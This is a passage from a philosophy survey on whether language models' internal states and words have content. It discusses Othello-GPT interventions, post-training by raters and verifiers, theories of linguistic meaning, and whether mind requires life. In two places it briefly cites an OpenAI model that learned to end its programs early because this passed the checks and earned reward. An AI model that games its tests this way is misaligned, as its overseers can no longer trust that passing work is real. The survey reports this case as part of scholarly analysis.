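These results show more than correlation. Changing the state changes the moves the model predicts, so the model uses the state. The model also fails as we would expect of something that misrepresents. After the change, the state no longer matches the game in the transcript, and the model predicts moves that would be legal if the state were accurate. Shea's track device fails in the same way when its register is wrong.

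The experiments tested how trained models work, so they give only indirect evidence about how the state got its function. But untrained models lack an accurate board state, and training changed the weights only in ways that improved the prediction of moves. The state is therefore probably there because it helped with those predictions.

The model uses more than its internal board state to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it often computes the legal moves before the layer where its board is completely correct. It may use shortcuts late in a game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Even then, altering the board state changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors.

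Other networks give similar results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They compared the models' internal states using a method that needs no labeled boards, and report up to 99 percent accuracy in recovering positions. When trained on all the random games, the models predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8 and 6.2 percent. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models worse at the game.

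The word "board" makes what the state represents sound clearer than it is. The random games had no physical board, and their positions were abstract and completely determined by the moves and the rules, so a skeptic could say that the state merely summarizes the transcript. Still, such a summary differs from a statistic about which moves tend to occur together, because different transcripts can lead to the same position, and the position determines which moves are legal. The altered boards that no game can reach are especially good evidence, because no transcript could have shown the model what follows them.

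Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that pre-training can produce only states about co-occurrence. But it doesn't show what happens when the facts can change without the text changing, because anOthello position changes only when someone makes a move, and the moves are the text the model is trained on. Poland, by contrast, could move its capital while everyone went on writing "Warsaw".

### Maps of colors and cities

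Researchers have found similar structures in models trained on ordinary text. Williams describes a study by Abdou and colleagues (2021), who compared a model's activations for words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". Words for similar colors tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest. Gurnee and Tegmark found activity that tracked the order in which events mentioned in a prompt occurred, and activity that tracked the locations of places.

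Matches between the structure of internal states and the structure of other things are easy to find. Williams points out that distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies. A language model's map of colors might also be a by-product. The model might use only the fact that certain color words occur in similar contexts, and the pattern of the words might happen to resemble the pattern of the colors. Williams therefore requires that the model *exploit* the match. The relations among its states must affect its processing, and its success at some task must depend on how well those relations match the thing they supposedly represent.

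An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) supports the first part of this. They identified a vector that a model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and inserted it while the model was processing other countries. The model then produced "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. In many other cases the vector moved the right city up the model's ranking without making it the answer, and in 37 percent of cases it had no effect.

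Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing the second part. They used probes to find the activity that corresponds to a city's latitude and longitude, then pushed that activity away from the city's true position. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activity toward the true position helped slightly.

Williams has two reservations about this experiment. The models had only been pre-trained, so their success should depend on how probable an answer is, not on whether it is true. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare how well the models' states fit geography with how well they fit word statistics. To make that comparison, Williams proposes that researchers adjust a model's states to fit either the real capitals or the most common pairs of country and city names, and see which adjustment improves its performance more. "Australia" may well occur with "Sydney"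 more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja".

Without such a comparison, the evidence about general language models remains weaker than the evidence about Othello-GPT. It shows that general models use maplike states, but not conclusively that these states represent the earth rather than how people write about it.

### Whose standard the answers had to meet

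Post-training seems to avoid this difficulty, because it can penalize an answer for being false. Williams agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière on this point. If the most likely continuation of a text is false, pre-training won't penalize it, but a human rater may.

Grindrod objects that post-training contributes little to what models can do, so it would be odd if such a "relatively marginal procedure" determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content doesn't depend on being impressive. Simple animals have contentful states, and a system might produce impressive output without having any. Post-training can introduce a new standard of success without creating the abilities needed to meet it.

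This reply seems right. Grindrod's premise has also become less secure because post-training matters more and more to what models can do, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in a 2026 post on the Brains Blog. But post-training can give functions only to the states it tests, so it may affect the content of some states but not others.

The more difficult objection is that raters reward what they *believe*. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, compares language models with frogs. A frog that misses flies goes hungry, so its detector's success depends directly on the world. A rater compares a model's answer with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the model derives its connection to the world from the raters. Developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the raters' preferences and supply the rewards. The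 chain from a fact to a reward then includes a belief, a rating and a prediction of ratings. As with the frog, a defender of the theory has to choose among near and distant candidates for what the model's states represent.

Millikan's solution for the frog doesn't obviously work for language models. She could exclude the retinal image as the content of the frog's state because images don't feed frogs. But in post-training, reward strengthens a state, and a fact affects the reward only if somebody believes it. By the same reasoning, the state's content should concern what raters believe, or even what they will approve of.

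The fact that a person decides when to reward a learner isn't enough to show that the learner's internal state represents that person's opinion. In Dretske's example, a rat got food for pressing a bar when a light was on. Suppose an experimenter releases the food by hand whenever he thinks the light is on, and is almost always right. It would be strange to say that the rat's state now represents his opinion, because the rat sees the light but can't detect what he thinks.

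Language models are in a different position, because human beliefs affect both their input and what earns them a reward. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide their training data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

Whether a model's internal state represents the facts or what its raters believe may depend on the raters' mistakes. Suppose raters judge 100 claims and are wrong about 10 of them. A state that followed the facts would lead to 90 rewards, while one that followed the raters' beliefs would lead to 100. If the mistakes are popular myths, they appear in text, and training can favor the state that follows beliefs. But if they are individual slips, such as misreading a date, nothing in the text predicts them, and the model can't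 do better than follow the facts. The training history then fits both interpretations about equally well. So the case that the state represents human beliefs is good where people share a misconception and much weaker elsewhere.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can understand things without having states directed at the world, so denying that language models have such states doesn't imply a low estimate of what they can do.

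Rhee (2026) takes a middle position in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, arguing that language models may have a derivative kind of reference, inherited from human practice. On this view, people's dealings with things shape language, and training turns the patterns in language into stable numerical relations. But getting information from people doesn't by itself make content derived. A person's thoughts about Napoleon are her own even if everything she knows about him came from other people.

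*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* bases functions on what people use a model for, so its account doesn't depend on the raters. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, a state that helps by carrying information about capitals misrepresents when it gets a capital wrong. The state's content is then about the world, but at least partly derived.

### When the program has to run

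Some training rewards depend on an automatic check instead of a person's opinion. A computer can run the code that a model writes, or test whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. A program that crashes fails the check, however good it looked to a reader. If a state persists because it helps a model pass such checks, it is no longer obvious that the state represents what people believe.

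How much this changes depends on where the standard comes from. Many people think that every fourth year is a leap year, but 1900 wasn't one. Suppose that most writers and raters make this mistake. A model whose training includes questions about dates will get different lessons from different kinds of training:

| Kind of training | What settles success | Lesson about 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | What people wrote | It was a leap year |
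| Ratings | What raters believe | It was a leap year |
| Comparison with an answer key | What the key's author wrote | It was a leap year, if the author shares the mistake |
| Running a program on dated records, such as old newspapers | Whether the computed weekdays match the printed ones | It was not a leap year |
| Checking a proof | Whether the conclusion follows from the stated calendar rule | It was not a leap year |

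An answer key is only a rater's opinion written down in advance. The tests for a program may have the same weakness, since somebody usually decides what output to expect. But when records establish the correct answer, a model can be rewarded for an answer that nearly everyone believes is wrong. It is hard to describe the resulting internal state as representing human beliefs, because it was useful where those beliefs were false.

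Proofs are a more limited case. Whether a step follows doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but as long as its premises stay the same, a proof can be valid whatever the world is like. If training favors certain states because they help the model find proofs, those states may be about logical relations, much as Othello-GPT's states are about positions in a game. This counts against the other two candidates, but it doesn't show that the model represents cats or cities.

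Running code also bears on another of Cojocariu's objections, about causation. A fly controls the frog's detector from moment to moment, so if you remove the fly, the detector stops responding. Fires, by contrast, are only distant causes of a language model's weights. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars, where going outside without protection is fatal. The settlers' language soon adapts, but the model keeps recommending stepping outside for fresh air.

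The Mars example shows that a model can be badly out of date, but not that its states lack content. A person who had slept through the journey might give the same advice and would be wrong. Text can also carry information about the present. When a model runs a program and reads the error message, the fault in the program affects the model's activations. If someone repairs the fault, the message disappears and the activations change. The fault plays much the same role as the fly, although it affects the model through text.

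Cojocariu also thinks that selection produces content only where mistakes endanger the organism itself. No program check meets that condition, but Dretske's account of learning doesn't include it.

A check that doesn't depend on opinion may still reward the wrong thing. In the OpenAI model that learned to end its programs early, the state plausibly meant *this run will pass*. That content is about the world, since it concerns what a computer will do, but it isn't the content the engineers wanted. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may be partly or wholly "alien", because its training may favor tracking features that matter for reward but people have no concepts for.

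Checks on physical actions cover more of the world. Google's Gemini Robotics, for example, learns from images, language, the positions of a robot's body and records of its actions. Some of its states persist because they help it choose actions that succeed, and success in lifting a cup depends on where the cup is. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that simply attaching a language model to a robot isn't enough, because the results of the robot's actions won't have shaped the model's states.

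Current training often combines several of these methods, which may make content more definite. Bergman argued that a belief's content is whatever condition helps in all of its uses. Suppose that one state helps a model continue a history book, satisfy a rater and write a program that computes weekdays correctly. Writers, raters and test authors make different mistakes, so no single set of human beliefs explains all these successes, but the calendar itself explains most of them. If the model uses the same state in each task, which an intervention could test, the state is more plausibly about the calendar than about anyone's opinion of it.

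## Whether a language model's words mean anything

If a chatbot prints "Canberra is the capital of Australia", we can ask what the words mean without asking what any state inside the model represents. The English sentence is true if Canberra is the capital, even if the model's internal state tracks only which words people tend to write. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod argues that philosophers have mostly judged models' output by theories of mental content, although theories of linguistic meaning suit the question better.

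A printed sentence has derived content, meaning that comes from people, and a model's words could have it too. But not everything shaped like a sentence has even derived content. Grindrod, adapting an example from Hilary Putnam, imagines an ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" as it crawls across a beach. We can read the line as English, but the ant hasn't used the sentence. The question is whether a model is more like the ant or more like us.

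### What keeps a word's meaning in place

Millikan (2014), in *The Language - Thought Partnership*, holds that a word or grammatical form has a "stabilizing function", an effect on hearers that encourages speakers to keep using the form and hearers to keep responding in the same way. Statements, for example, have the function of producing true beliefs. If they never did, hearers would stop believing them, and speakers would have little reason to make them. The effect only has to occur often enough to be worthwhile, just as a child may keep begging for sweets even though the parents rarely give in.

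Nobody has to intend this function. When a small child says "More juice!", one function of the words is to make a parent believe that she wants juice, though the child may have no concept of belief. Whether a sentence is true or false also depends on how it performs its function, as with the honeybee's dance. "There is juice in the fridge" gives hearers a true belief only if there is juice in the fridge, so that is its truth condition.

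Words inherit a function from earlier uses, and a speaker's purpose can add a second one, as when a guest says "pass the salt" to complain about the cooking. If a language model has no purposes, its words may have only the inherited function.

### From people's uses to a model's output

Grindrod's case for applying this theory to language models comes to roughly the following:

1. A model copies its words, and its ways of combining them, from people's earlier uses.
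2. A copy inherits the function of the line of uses it belongs to.
3. That function, and the way the words perform it, determine what they mean.
4. So a model's words have meaning, even if the model has no thoughts.

The first step is plausible on Millikan's definition of copying, which requires that the copy would have differed if the original had. If English speakers had always called parsley "basil" and basil "parsley", a model trained on their recipes would have switched the words too. The ant's line isn't a copy, because it would have been the same if English had never existed. The first sentence from Swamp LLM, whose weights match a trained model's by chance, isn't a copy either.

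Besides copying, Grindrod requires that a word's stabilizing function help explain why the word appears on a given occasion. Pre-training makes a model sensitive to the circumstances in which people use "parsley", so the model produces the word where a person would have had a use for it. Grindrod contrasts this with a bi-gram model, which generates each word based only on the previous one.

This contrast seems to be a matter of degree. "Parsley" often follows "chopped" because cooks wanted to tell readers about parsley, so the word's function also helps explain why it appears in the bigram model's output. The model's main failure is in copying grammar that extends beyond neighboring words, so its strings often don't form sentences with truth conditions.

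Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion using Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans held that each name belongs to a practice, which includes a body of information that people associate with the name's bearer. He calls people producers if they deal with the bearer directly and can add to this information, and consumers if they only receive it. (This isn't Millikan's distinction between producers and consumers of signals.) Everyone who now uses the name "Aristotle" is a consumer, but we all succeed in talking about him.

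Language models may be consumers too. They have stored a great deal of information about names, and early models could often tell whether a name in a text stood for a person, a place or an organization. Evans also thought that a speaker must intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops this condition. On Grindrod's modified version of the theory, models use names meaningfully but depend on people to keep the names connected to things. A model with a camera might depend on people less, because it could itself gather new information about a named object.

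### A parrot, a printing press and a new word

A parrot that has learned to say "Nero played while Rome burned" creates a difficulty for the second step. The parrot copied the sentence, since it would have learned a different one if its owner had said something else. So the sentence should inherit its usual meaning, but Grindrod wants to distinguish models from parrots.

One answer is that the parrot has copied only a sound. In *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts* (2021), Millikan describes the convention behind a statement as a pattern that includes the hearer's response as well as the speaker's words, and the parrot's squawk is not part of such a pattern. A language model reproduces much more of the pattern. When someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, it gives the name, and the reader completes the pattern by believing the answer.

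But it may be simpler to accept that the parrot's sentence has a meaning. If a fault sets off a recorded announcement that the train to Leeds is late, the announcement is false if the train is on time, although nobody has told the passengers anything. The parrot's sentence could be true or false in the same way. The parrot still can't use the sentence to tell anyone something, and whether a model can do that is also a separate question from whether its words have meaning.

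A printing press isn't sensitive to what words are for, yet the words it copies keep their meaning, so whatever does the copying doesn't need thoughts. However, a book has an author, whereas a model produces sentences that nobody has written before. This difference matters less than it seems, because people also produce new sentences, and for Millikan these get their meaning from words and grammatical forms that the speaker has copied. The second step therefore has to apply to those words and forms rather than to whole texts.

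A word that the model invents is harder to explain. Suppose a user asks for a name for the smell of old libraries, and the model suggests "glorp". "Glorp" has no earlier uses from which it could inherit a function. If a person had coined it, Millikan could derive its function from the person's intention. A model's word might get a derived function from the mechanisms that training produced, but only if training gave those mechanisms suitable functions. The argument would then depend on what goes on inside the model, a dependence it was meant to avoid.

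A language model can introduce a new word through an existing convention. In "Let's call that smell glorp", every other word is familiar, and so is the formula for introducing a name. Readers can follow the convention and start using the word. If they keep using it because it helps them talk about the smell, later uses will have a stabilizing function of their own. Inheritance thus explains the meaning of nearly everything a model writes, except new words that appear without explanation.

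### Sita and the bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produces them with the right intentions. They think language models have no such intentions, and conclude that the models' output means nothing.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks the object is a flying mammal, but it is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this, so they take her to be talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge Sita's statement false. If it is, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

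They argue more generally that something has to connect a speaker's words to one set of conventions, because the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking. Sita has such an intention if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", even if the intention isn't conscious.

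Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have nothing comparable, partly because a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever meaning is relevant. The encoding is the same only at the start of processing. Current language models are transformers, which, as Grindrod explains, then adjust each word's encoding to fit the surrounding text. "Bat" therefore ends up with different encodings in sentences about caves and about cricket, and the difference can affect what the model writes next. These encodings play a role at least somewhat like that of Sita's concepts, though this doesn't show that the model has concepts.

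Millikan gives a reason to doubt that intentions are necessary. People raise a hand to vote and also to ask to speak. Whether a particular raised hand is a vote or a request to speak depends on which earlier cases it was copied from. We can apply this to a chatbot's statement that a bat is a mammal. If English speakers had called the animal a "flittermouse", the chatbot would have printed "flittermouse". If they had renamed the sports equipment instead, it would still have printed "bat". So the chatbot copied "bat" from uses of the word for the animal.

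This also explains Sita's case. She believes an animal is in the window, so she copies the uses of "bat" for animals. Her intention matters because it determines which uses she copies, and the surrounding text might do the same in a model.

Sometimes nothing may settle what a model's words mean. If a model prints "A bat is stuck in the window" with no surrounding text, the sentence may derive as much from one meaning of "bat" as from the other. Similarly, nothing may settle whom Malik is being compared with in "Malik is quite tall". If he is 130 centimeters tall, the sentence may be true if he is being compared with other five-year-olds, but not if he is being compared with people in general. Grindrod admits that words like these need much more work, and mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what comes later in a conversation can settle what an earlier word referred to. Even if some of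 a model's sentences have no definite meaning, others may still have one.

### Whether deference is enough

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's words can refer because the model got them from a community that already used them to refer. In a version of their example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She has never heard of Peano before, and Gödel actually proved it. Yet when she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, so she can refer to him without knowing anything true about him.

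Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy refers to Peano only because she implicitly intends to use the name as the website did. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. They add that a general intention to speak as the community does wouldn't determine which meaning of "bat" is relevant.

Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" after the emperor got the name from other people, but doesn't refer to the emperor when calling the aardvark. Getting a name from others is therefore not enough to refer to what they refer to. The owner lacks the intention to refer to the emperor, but also hasn't taken up the practice of using the name to pass on information about him, so the example doesn't show that the intention is what's required. A model that answers questions about Napoleon has reproduced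 much of that practice.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the apparent meaning of models' output as "ersatz meaning". They say we pretend that a competent speaker wrote the words, and that this often helps us learn things. They accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, but only because it preserves what Carson intended to communicate. On their view, if a chatbot prints that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, the sentence is strictly neither true nor false. That is hard to believe, since we can judge the English sentence false without pretending anything about the chatbot.

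They also imagine a community whose texts have exactly the same statistical patterns as ours, although the words mean something different. Training on those texts would produce the same model as training on ours. This is a good objection to the claim that models respond to meaning itself rather than to its effects on how people arrange words. It doesn't refute the argument from copying, because a printing press would also print the same letters for both communities, and the letters would mean different things in each.

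### Theories of meaning that were made for humans

Kripke holds that a name gets its reference at a naming event and then passes along a chain of speakers who each intend to keep the reference they received. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever think such details may reflect how humans happen to communicate rather than what meaning requires. They propose keeping the general idea that meaning depends on a system's relations to its surroundings and replacing the parts of the theory that fit only humans.

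Cappelen and Dever's example is an imaginary program, SmartCredit, that classifies a loan applicant called Lucie as high risk. SmartCredit has no intentions and has never taken part in a naming ceremony. But programmers trained it on past cases labeled "high risk" or "low risk", and adjusted it when its answers didn't match the labels. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training takes the place of the ceremony, so the output means *high risk*. To explain how the output can be about Lucie, they borrow Evans's idea that a body of information is about its dominant source. They use teleosemantics to explain how the program attributes the property to her, and leave open whether the relevant function comes from its designers, from something like its own survival, or from the people and program together.

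The disjunction problem returns if a programmer wrongly labels three reliable borrowers as high risk, because the program's output could then mean either *high risk* or *high risk or one of those three people*. In such cases, Cappelen and Dever prefer the theory of meaning that gives the program's interpreters the most knowledge, which presumably favors *high risk*. This makes meaning depend partly on what interpreters need. That would be a serious problem for an account of original content, but it matters less for public words, because their content is derived anyway.

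Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people share the name Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of a model's information about the name, the model would apparently refer to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. The example of Lucie suggests an answer. The information about her comes from her own application, so the source that matters could be the file the model is using rather than everything it has learned about the name.

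### Who holds what

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate into five standard positions and adds a sixth. The positions differ on whether models have "inferential" meaning, which consists in relations among expressions, and whether their words refer to things in the world. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, for example, think models capture inferential meaning but not reference. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that training on text alone can't teach a model meaning.

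| Position | Some of those who hold it, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|
| Models have only patterns of words, without meaning | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| They have inferential meaning but no reference | Piantadosi and Hill |
| They also have reference, because their internal structure matches other things | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| They also have reference, because they belong to chains of communication | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen |
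| Only chatbots have reference, because they learn from human feedback | Butlin, in 2021; Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| Internal structure and chains of communication both give models reference | Søgaard |

The fifth description oversimplifies the view of Coelho Mollo and Millière, who allow that pre-training may be enough in some limited domains. Grindrod is closest to the fourth position. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are closest to the first, and they deny that even a model's "and" has a meaning, because an electrical circuit can follow the same rules as "and" without joining any statements.

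Søgaard objects that the fourth position is too permissive, because any model trained on text has a causal connection to that text, even a model that has learned only that a capital letter often follows a period. The argument from copying avoids this result, because such a model hasn't learned to reproduce words.

Søgaard also imagines two models that complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the link between "slams" and "door", and the other on an accidental link between "Benny" and "door". Søgaard counts this against the fourth position because the first model seems to understand the language better, although both have the same connection to the text. But this is a difference in understanding, and the word still means *door* in both outputs, since both models copied it from English.

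## Whether the theory ties mind to life

Words have functions and meanings, but they aren't alive and don't have minds. Teleosemantics can still seem to imply that mind depends on life, because its standard examples of functions are hearts, eyes and bee dances. The idea itself is old. According to *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, people once commonly thought of life as a bridge between the mental and the physical, as Aristotle did. Descartes instead treated life as mechanism, which left the relation between mind and matter as the basic problem. Later writers, including Herbert Spencer and John Dewey, again argued that life and mind are continuous.

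### Two claims about life and mind

In a paper on Spencer and Dewey, published in 1994 and revised in 1996, Godfrey-Smith distinguished weak and strong versions of life-mind continuity. Oest (2024), in *Life-mind continuity*, quotes both definitions. The weak version holds that cognition is something living systems do, and that everything with a mind is alive but not everything alive has a mind. The strong version holds that life and mind share a basic pattern of organization, and that the functional properties typical of mind are an enriched version of those fundamental to life. For example, planning next week's meals might be a far more elaborate form of what a bacterium does when it swims toward sugar. The 1994 definition, which Wheeler (2011) quotes in part in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?*, refers to shared organizational "principles" rather than "properties", but the idea is the same.

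Despite the names, not every version of the strong thesis implies the weak one. Godfrey-Smith argued that if the pattern of mind includes the pattern of life, then anything that thinks must have a lot of what it takes to be alive. As Oest points out, something could have a lot of what it takes without being alive. Godfrey-Smith later explained that he meant a version that does imply the weak thesis. But Wanja Wiese and Karl Friston use "strong continuity" for a thesis that allows for minds that aren't alive.

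Other authors use these terms differently. For Andy Clark, strong continuity would be true if the concepts needed to understand life, such as self-organization, were also central to understanding the mind. Evan Thompson defends a "deep continuity" that covers experience as well as organization, and holds that every living thing has a mind in some minimal sense. The claim that there is mind wherever there is life, which Matthew Sims calls the "entailment thesis", doesn't follow from Godfrey-Smith's strong thesis. Oest recommends asking separately which things have minds and what life and mind have in common, because answering one question needn't settle the other.

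### An argument for weak continuity

Teleosemantics suggests the following argument:

1. Anything with a mind has states with original content.
2. Original content requires proper functions.
3. Proper functions require a history of selection.
4. Only living things undergo selection.
5. So anything with a mind is alive.

This would establish only half of weak continuity, since it leaves open whether every living thing has a mind.

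Some teleosemanticists may already have to reject the premise that minds need content. Neander and Papineau allow that Swampman may be conscious although none of his states is really about anything. If consciousness is enough for a mind, Swampman may have a mind without content. He is alive, so he isn't a counterexample to weak continuity. But without that premise, the argument couldn't rule out a conscious machine whose states had no content.

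The central claim of teleosemantics is that content requires functions, so anyone who prefers success semantics, for example, will reject the argument at this premise. Nanay, Piccinini, and Mossio and colleagues accept functions but deny that they require selection. This is only a small problem for weak continuity, because their theories tie biological functions more closely to living bodies than selection does. Someone who mainly wanted to defend weak continuity might do better to adopt one of their theories.

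The weakest premise is that only living things undergo selection. Words persist because of their effects, and they aren't alive. A defender could answer that living people do the copying, but this answer works less well for trained networks. If training confers functions, some of them belong to the network rather than to its makers. Nobody wanted OpenAI's model to end its programs early, but it learned to do so because this earned rewards. Whether we call training a kind of selection or a separate source of functions, something that isn't alive can have functions of its own, and the choice affects only which premise is false.

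The argument has another gap, which doesn't depend on whether machines exist. A dead animal's heart still has the function of pumping, because functions depend on the past. Suppose that surgeons gradually replaced all of a woman's cells with artificial parts that did the same work, until nothing in her grew or metabolized. Learning would still have shaped the states that guide her, and teleosemantics gives no reason to think that those states would lose their content when the last cell was gone. Oest mentions that a mind might begin in a living thing and outlast its life. Unless the woman still counts as alive, hers would be an example. So a history of selection among living things shows at most that a mind *came from* something alive.

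### Whether dependence on living makers is enough

Every trained machine so far has come from living things. People built the computers, chose what to reward and wrote most of the training text. One could therefore fall back on the weaker claim that every mind is either alive or made by something alive.

A mind's origin in living things isn't enough for weak continuity, Godfrey-Smith's thesis that anything with a mind is alive. A wristwatch exists only because of living things, but that doesn't make keeping time an activity of living systems. If a machine in an empty factory had a mind, the thesis would be false, however many people had worked on the machine.

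It isn't clear that teleosemantics supports even the weaker claim that content requires a living thing somewhere in its history. Suppose lightning in the swamp assembled Shea's track device and its charger. The device's states would have no functions at first. But on Shea's theory, they could represent positions once the device had learned to return to the charger, even though no living thing had been involved.

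Millikan could deny this, because a learning mechanism made by lightning has no function from which learned functions could derive. But her theory requires copying at the start rather than life. If lightning produced a computer that happened to run an evolutionary algorithm, the networks it evolved would have direct proper functions, as hearts do. Such an accident is extremely improbable, so in practice minds may always depend on life. But that dependence would result from how selection gets started in our world, not from what content is.

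### Life without content, and content without life

Swampman digests his food and heals when he is hurt. On the historical theory, he has no contentful states when he first appears, so living organization isn't enough for content. This alone is compatible with strong continuity, on which minds have an *enriched* version of life's organization and not everything alive need have a mind. But Swampman has the enriched version too, because his brain is organized exactly as Davidson's was. If content is essential to having a mind, then Davidson had a mind and Swampman doesn't, and their organization can't explain the difference.

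A trained network poses the opposite problem. It doesn't repair itself or make its own parts, and it stops when somebody cuts the power. If training can still give its states content, content doesn't require the organization of a living body. This would count less directly against strong continuity, because a network might have contentful states without having a mind.

### Content as an enriched function

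On another reading of the strong thesis, teleosemantics supports it. Godfrey-Smith's definition mentions functional properties, and proper functions seem as fundamental to living things as anything. A bee's dance has the same general kind of function as a heart, but it also has a producer, a consumer and a mapping rule, and these additions give it content. Oest complains that the literature does not explain what "enrichment" is, and these additions could be part of the explanation.

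It also fits Godfrey-Smith's view of cognition as a whole. In *Naturalism and teleology*, a 1996 chapter, he proposes that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with the complexity of its environment. If all the food around a creature is safe, it can eat whatever food it finds. If some of the food is poisonous, it needs inner states that differ from case to case, and a way of acting on them. On this view, cognition has a function just as digestion does, but it is useful only where conditions vary.

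Wheeler suggests a different kind of enrichment, which begins with genes. When a cell makes a protein, triplets of chemical units in its genetic material determine which amino acids it adds. The pairing of triplets with amino acids is arbitrary in the sense that a different code could have done the same job. One part of the cell's machinery produces the genetic message and another uses it. Wheeler thinks these features justify calling the genes' contribution representational, even though genes never determine an organism's form by themselves. In Mississippi alligators, for instance, nest temperature determines the sex of the young.

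Wheeler thinks brain states can play a similar role in behavior. A driver may get to San Jose partly by remembering the way and partly by following road signs, so the brain's contribution can be representational without specifying the whole route. On this account, minds reuse a structure already found in life, but nothing about a gene is mental. Wheeler offers this only as a sketch, and concedes that genes may code for proteins without coding for bodily traits. The account is close to Millikan's theory, since both require one part of a system to use what another part produces.

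These proposals make strong continuity plausible, but the pattern they describe isn't unique to living things. Words and can openers have proper functions too, and a network trained to steer a robot could have a producer, a consumer and a mapping rule without being alive. So if content is an enriched function, teleosemantics supports the kind of strong thesis that Wiese and Friston accept, on which minds resemble living things but needn't be alive. The strong thesis then survives while the weak one fails. This would be paradoxical if the weak thesis were a weaker version of the strong one, but Oest argues that it isn't.

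### Whose purposes they are

Those who base functions on self-maintenance will say that this misses what is special about life. Thompson, whose 2007 book Wheeler discusses, starts from *autopoiesis*, or self-production. A living cell is a network of chemical reactions that makes its own membrane, and the membrane keeps the network together. Because the cell can fail to keep itself going, some conditions are good for it and others are bad. Sugar is food for a bacterium because of how the bacterium lives, whether or not anyone observes it.

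Ezequiel Di Paolo adds that without autopoiesis, a system's purposes would exist only for an observer. A trained network seems to be a good example. It succeeds when its loss is low or its reward is high, because engineers defined success that way, and whether its answers are right makes no difference to its survival as a physical object. On this view, training could at most make a network behave as if its states had purposes.

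Wheeler finds a difficulty in Thompson's version of the view. Thompson also applies the idea of a self-maintaining system to nervous systems and insect colonies, which, unlike cells, don't produce a physical boundary around themselves. Like cells, they are *autonomous*, meaning roughly that their processes depend on one another and together keep the system distinct from its surroundings. But if autonomy is enough to give a colony purposes, it is hard to see why purposes should require the chemistry of a cell. A machine with the right organization might then have purposes without being alive. This argument doesn't extend to an ordinary trained network, which doesn't maintain itself in either sense.

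A second difficulty is that animals represent many things that don't help them stay alive. Pacific salmon find the stream where they hatched partly by its smell, and they die after breeding there. If a salmon's inner state leads it to the wrong stream, the state seems to be in error, but getting it right wouldn't have kept the salmon alive. Selection explains the error easily, because earlier salmon left offspring by finding the right stream. A defender of self-maintenance can reply that the salmon helps to maintain its lineage. But the standard is then no longer one organism's survival, and a lineage that persists because of what its members do comes very close to having a history of selection.

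Di Paolo's point may be better as a claim about minds than about content. The register in Shea's device can be wrong even if nothing is good or bad for the device, so a state can have a standard of correctness without mistakes mattering to the system it belongs to. If mistakes must matter to a system for it to have a mind, then a machine could have contentful states without having a mind.

### Representation in very simple organisms

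Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, give the example of automatic headlights, which rely on a signal that tracks how dark it is but can be wrong. If someone covers the sensor at noon, the signal wrongly switches on the lights. Such a signal has content on any theory that accepts design functions, but nobody thinks the car has a mind.

The content of the car's signal may be derived, but the content of some natural signals isn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories, Millikan's theory arguably implies that all living beings have representations, and Shea's seems to imply that many plants and bacteria do. Tyler Burge considers this a reason to reject such theories. He thinks we should attribute representations only where they explain something that we can't explain otherwise. Once we know how a bacterium's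 magnets turn it and why that used to be useful, we seem to explain nothing more by saying that the magnets represent the direction of oxygen-free water.

Marc Artiga accepts that very simple organisms have representations. He replies that Burge begs the question in arguing that the word "representation" explains nothing in these cases. If teleosemantics is right, a biologist who explains why a bacterium's internal magnets were useful in the past is already describing a representation. This is a fair reply, but it makes representation much more ordinary than we might have expected.

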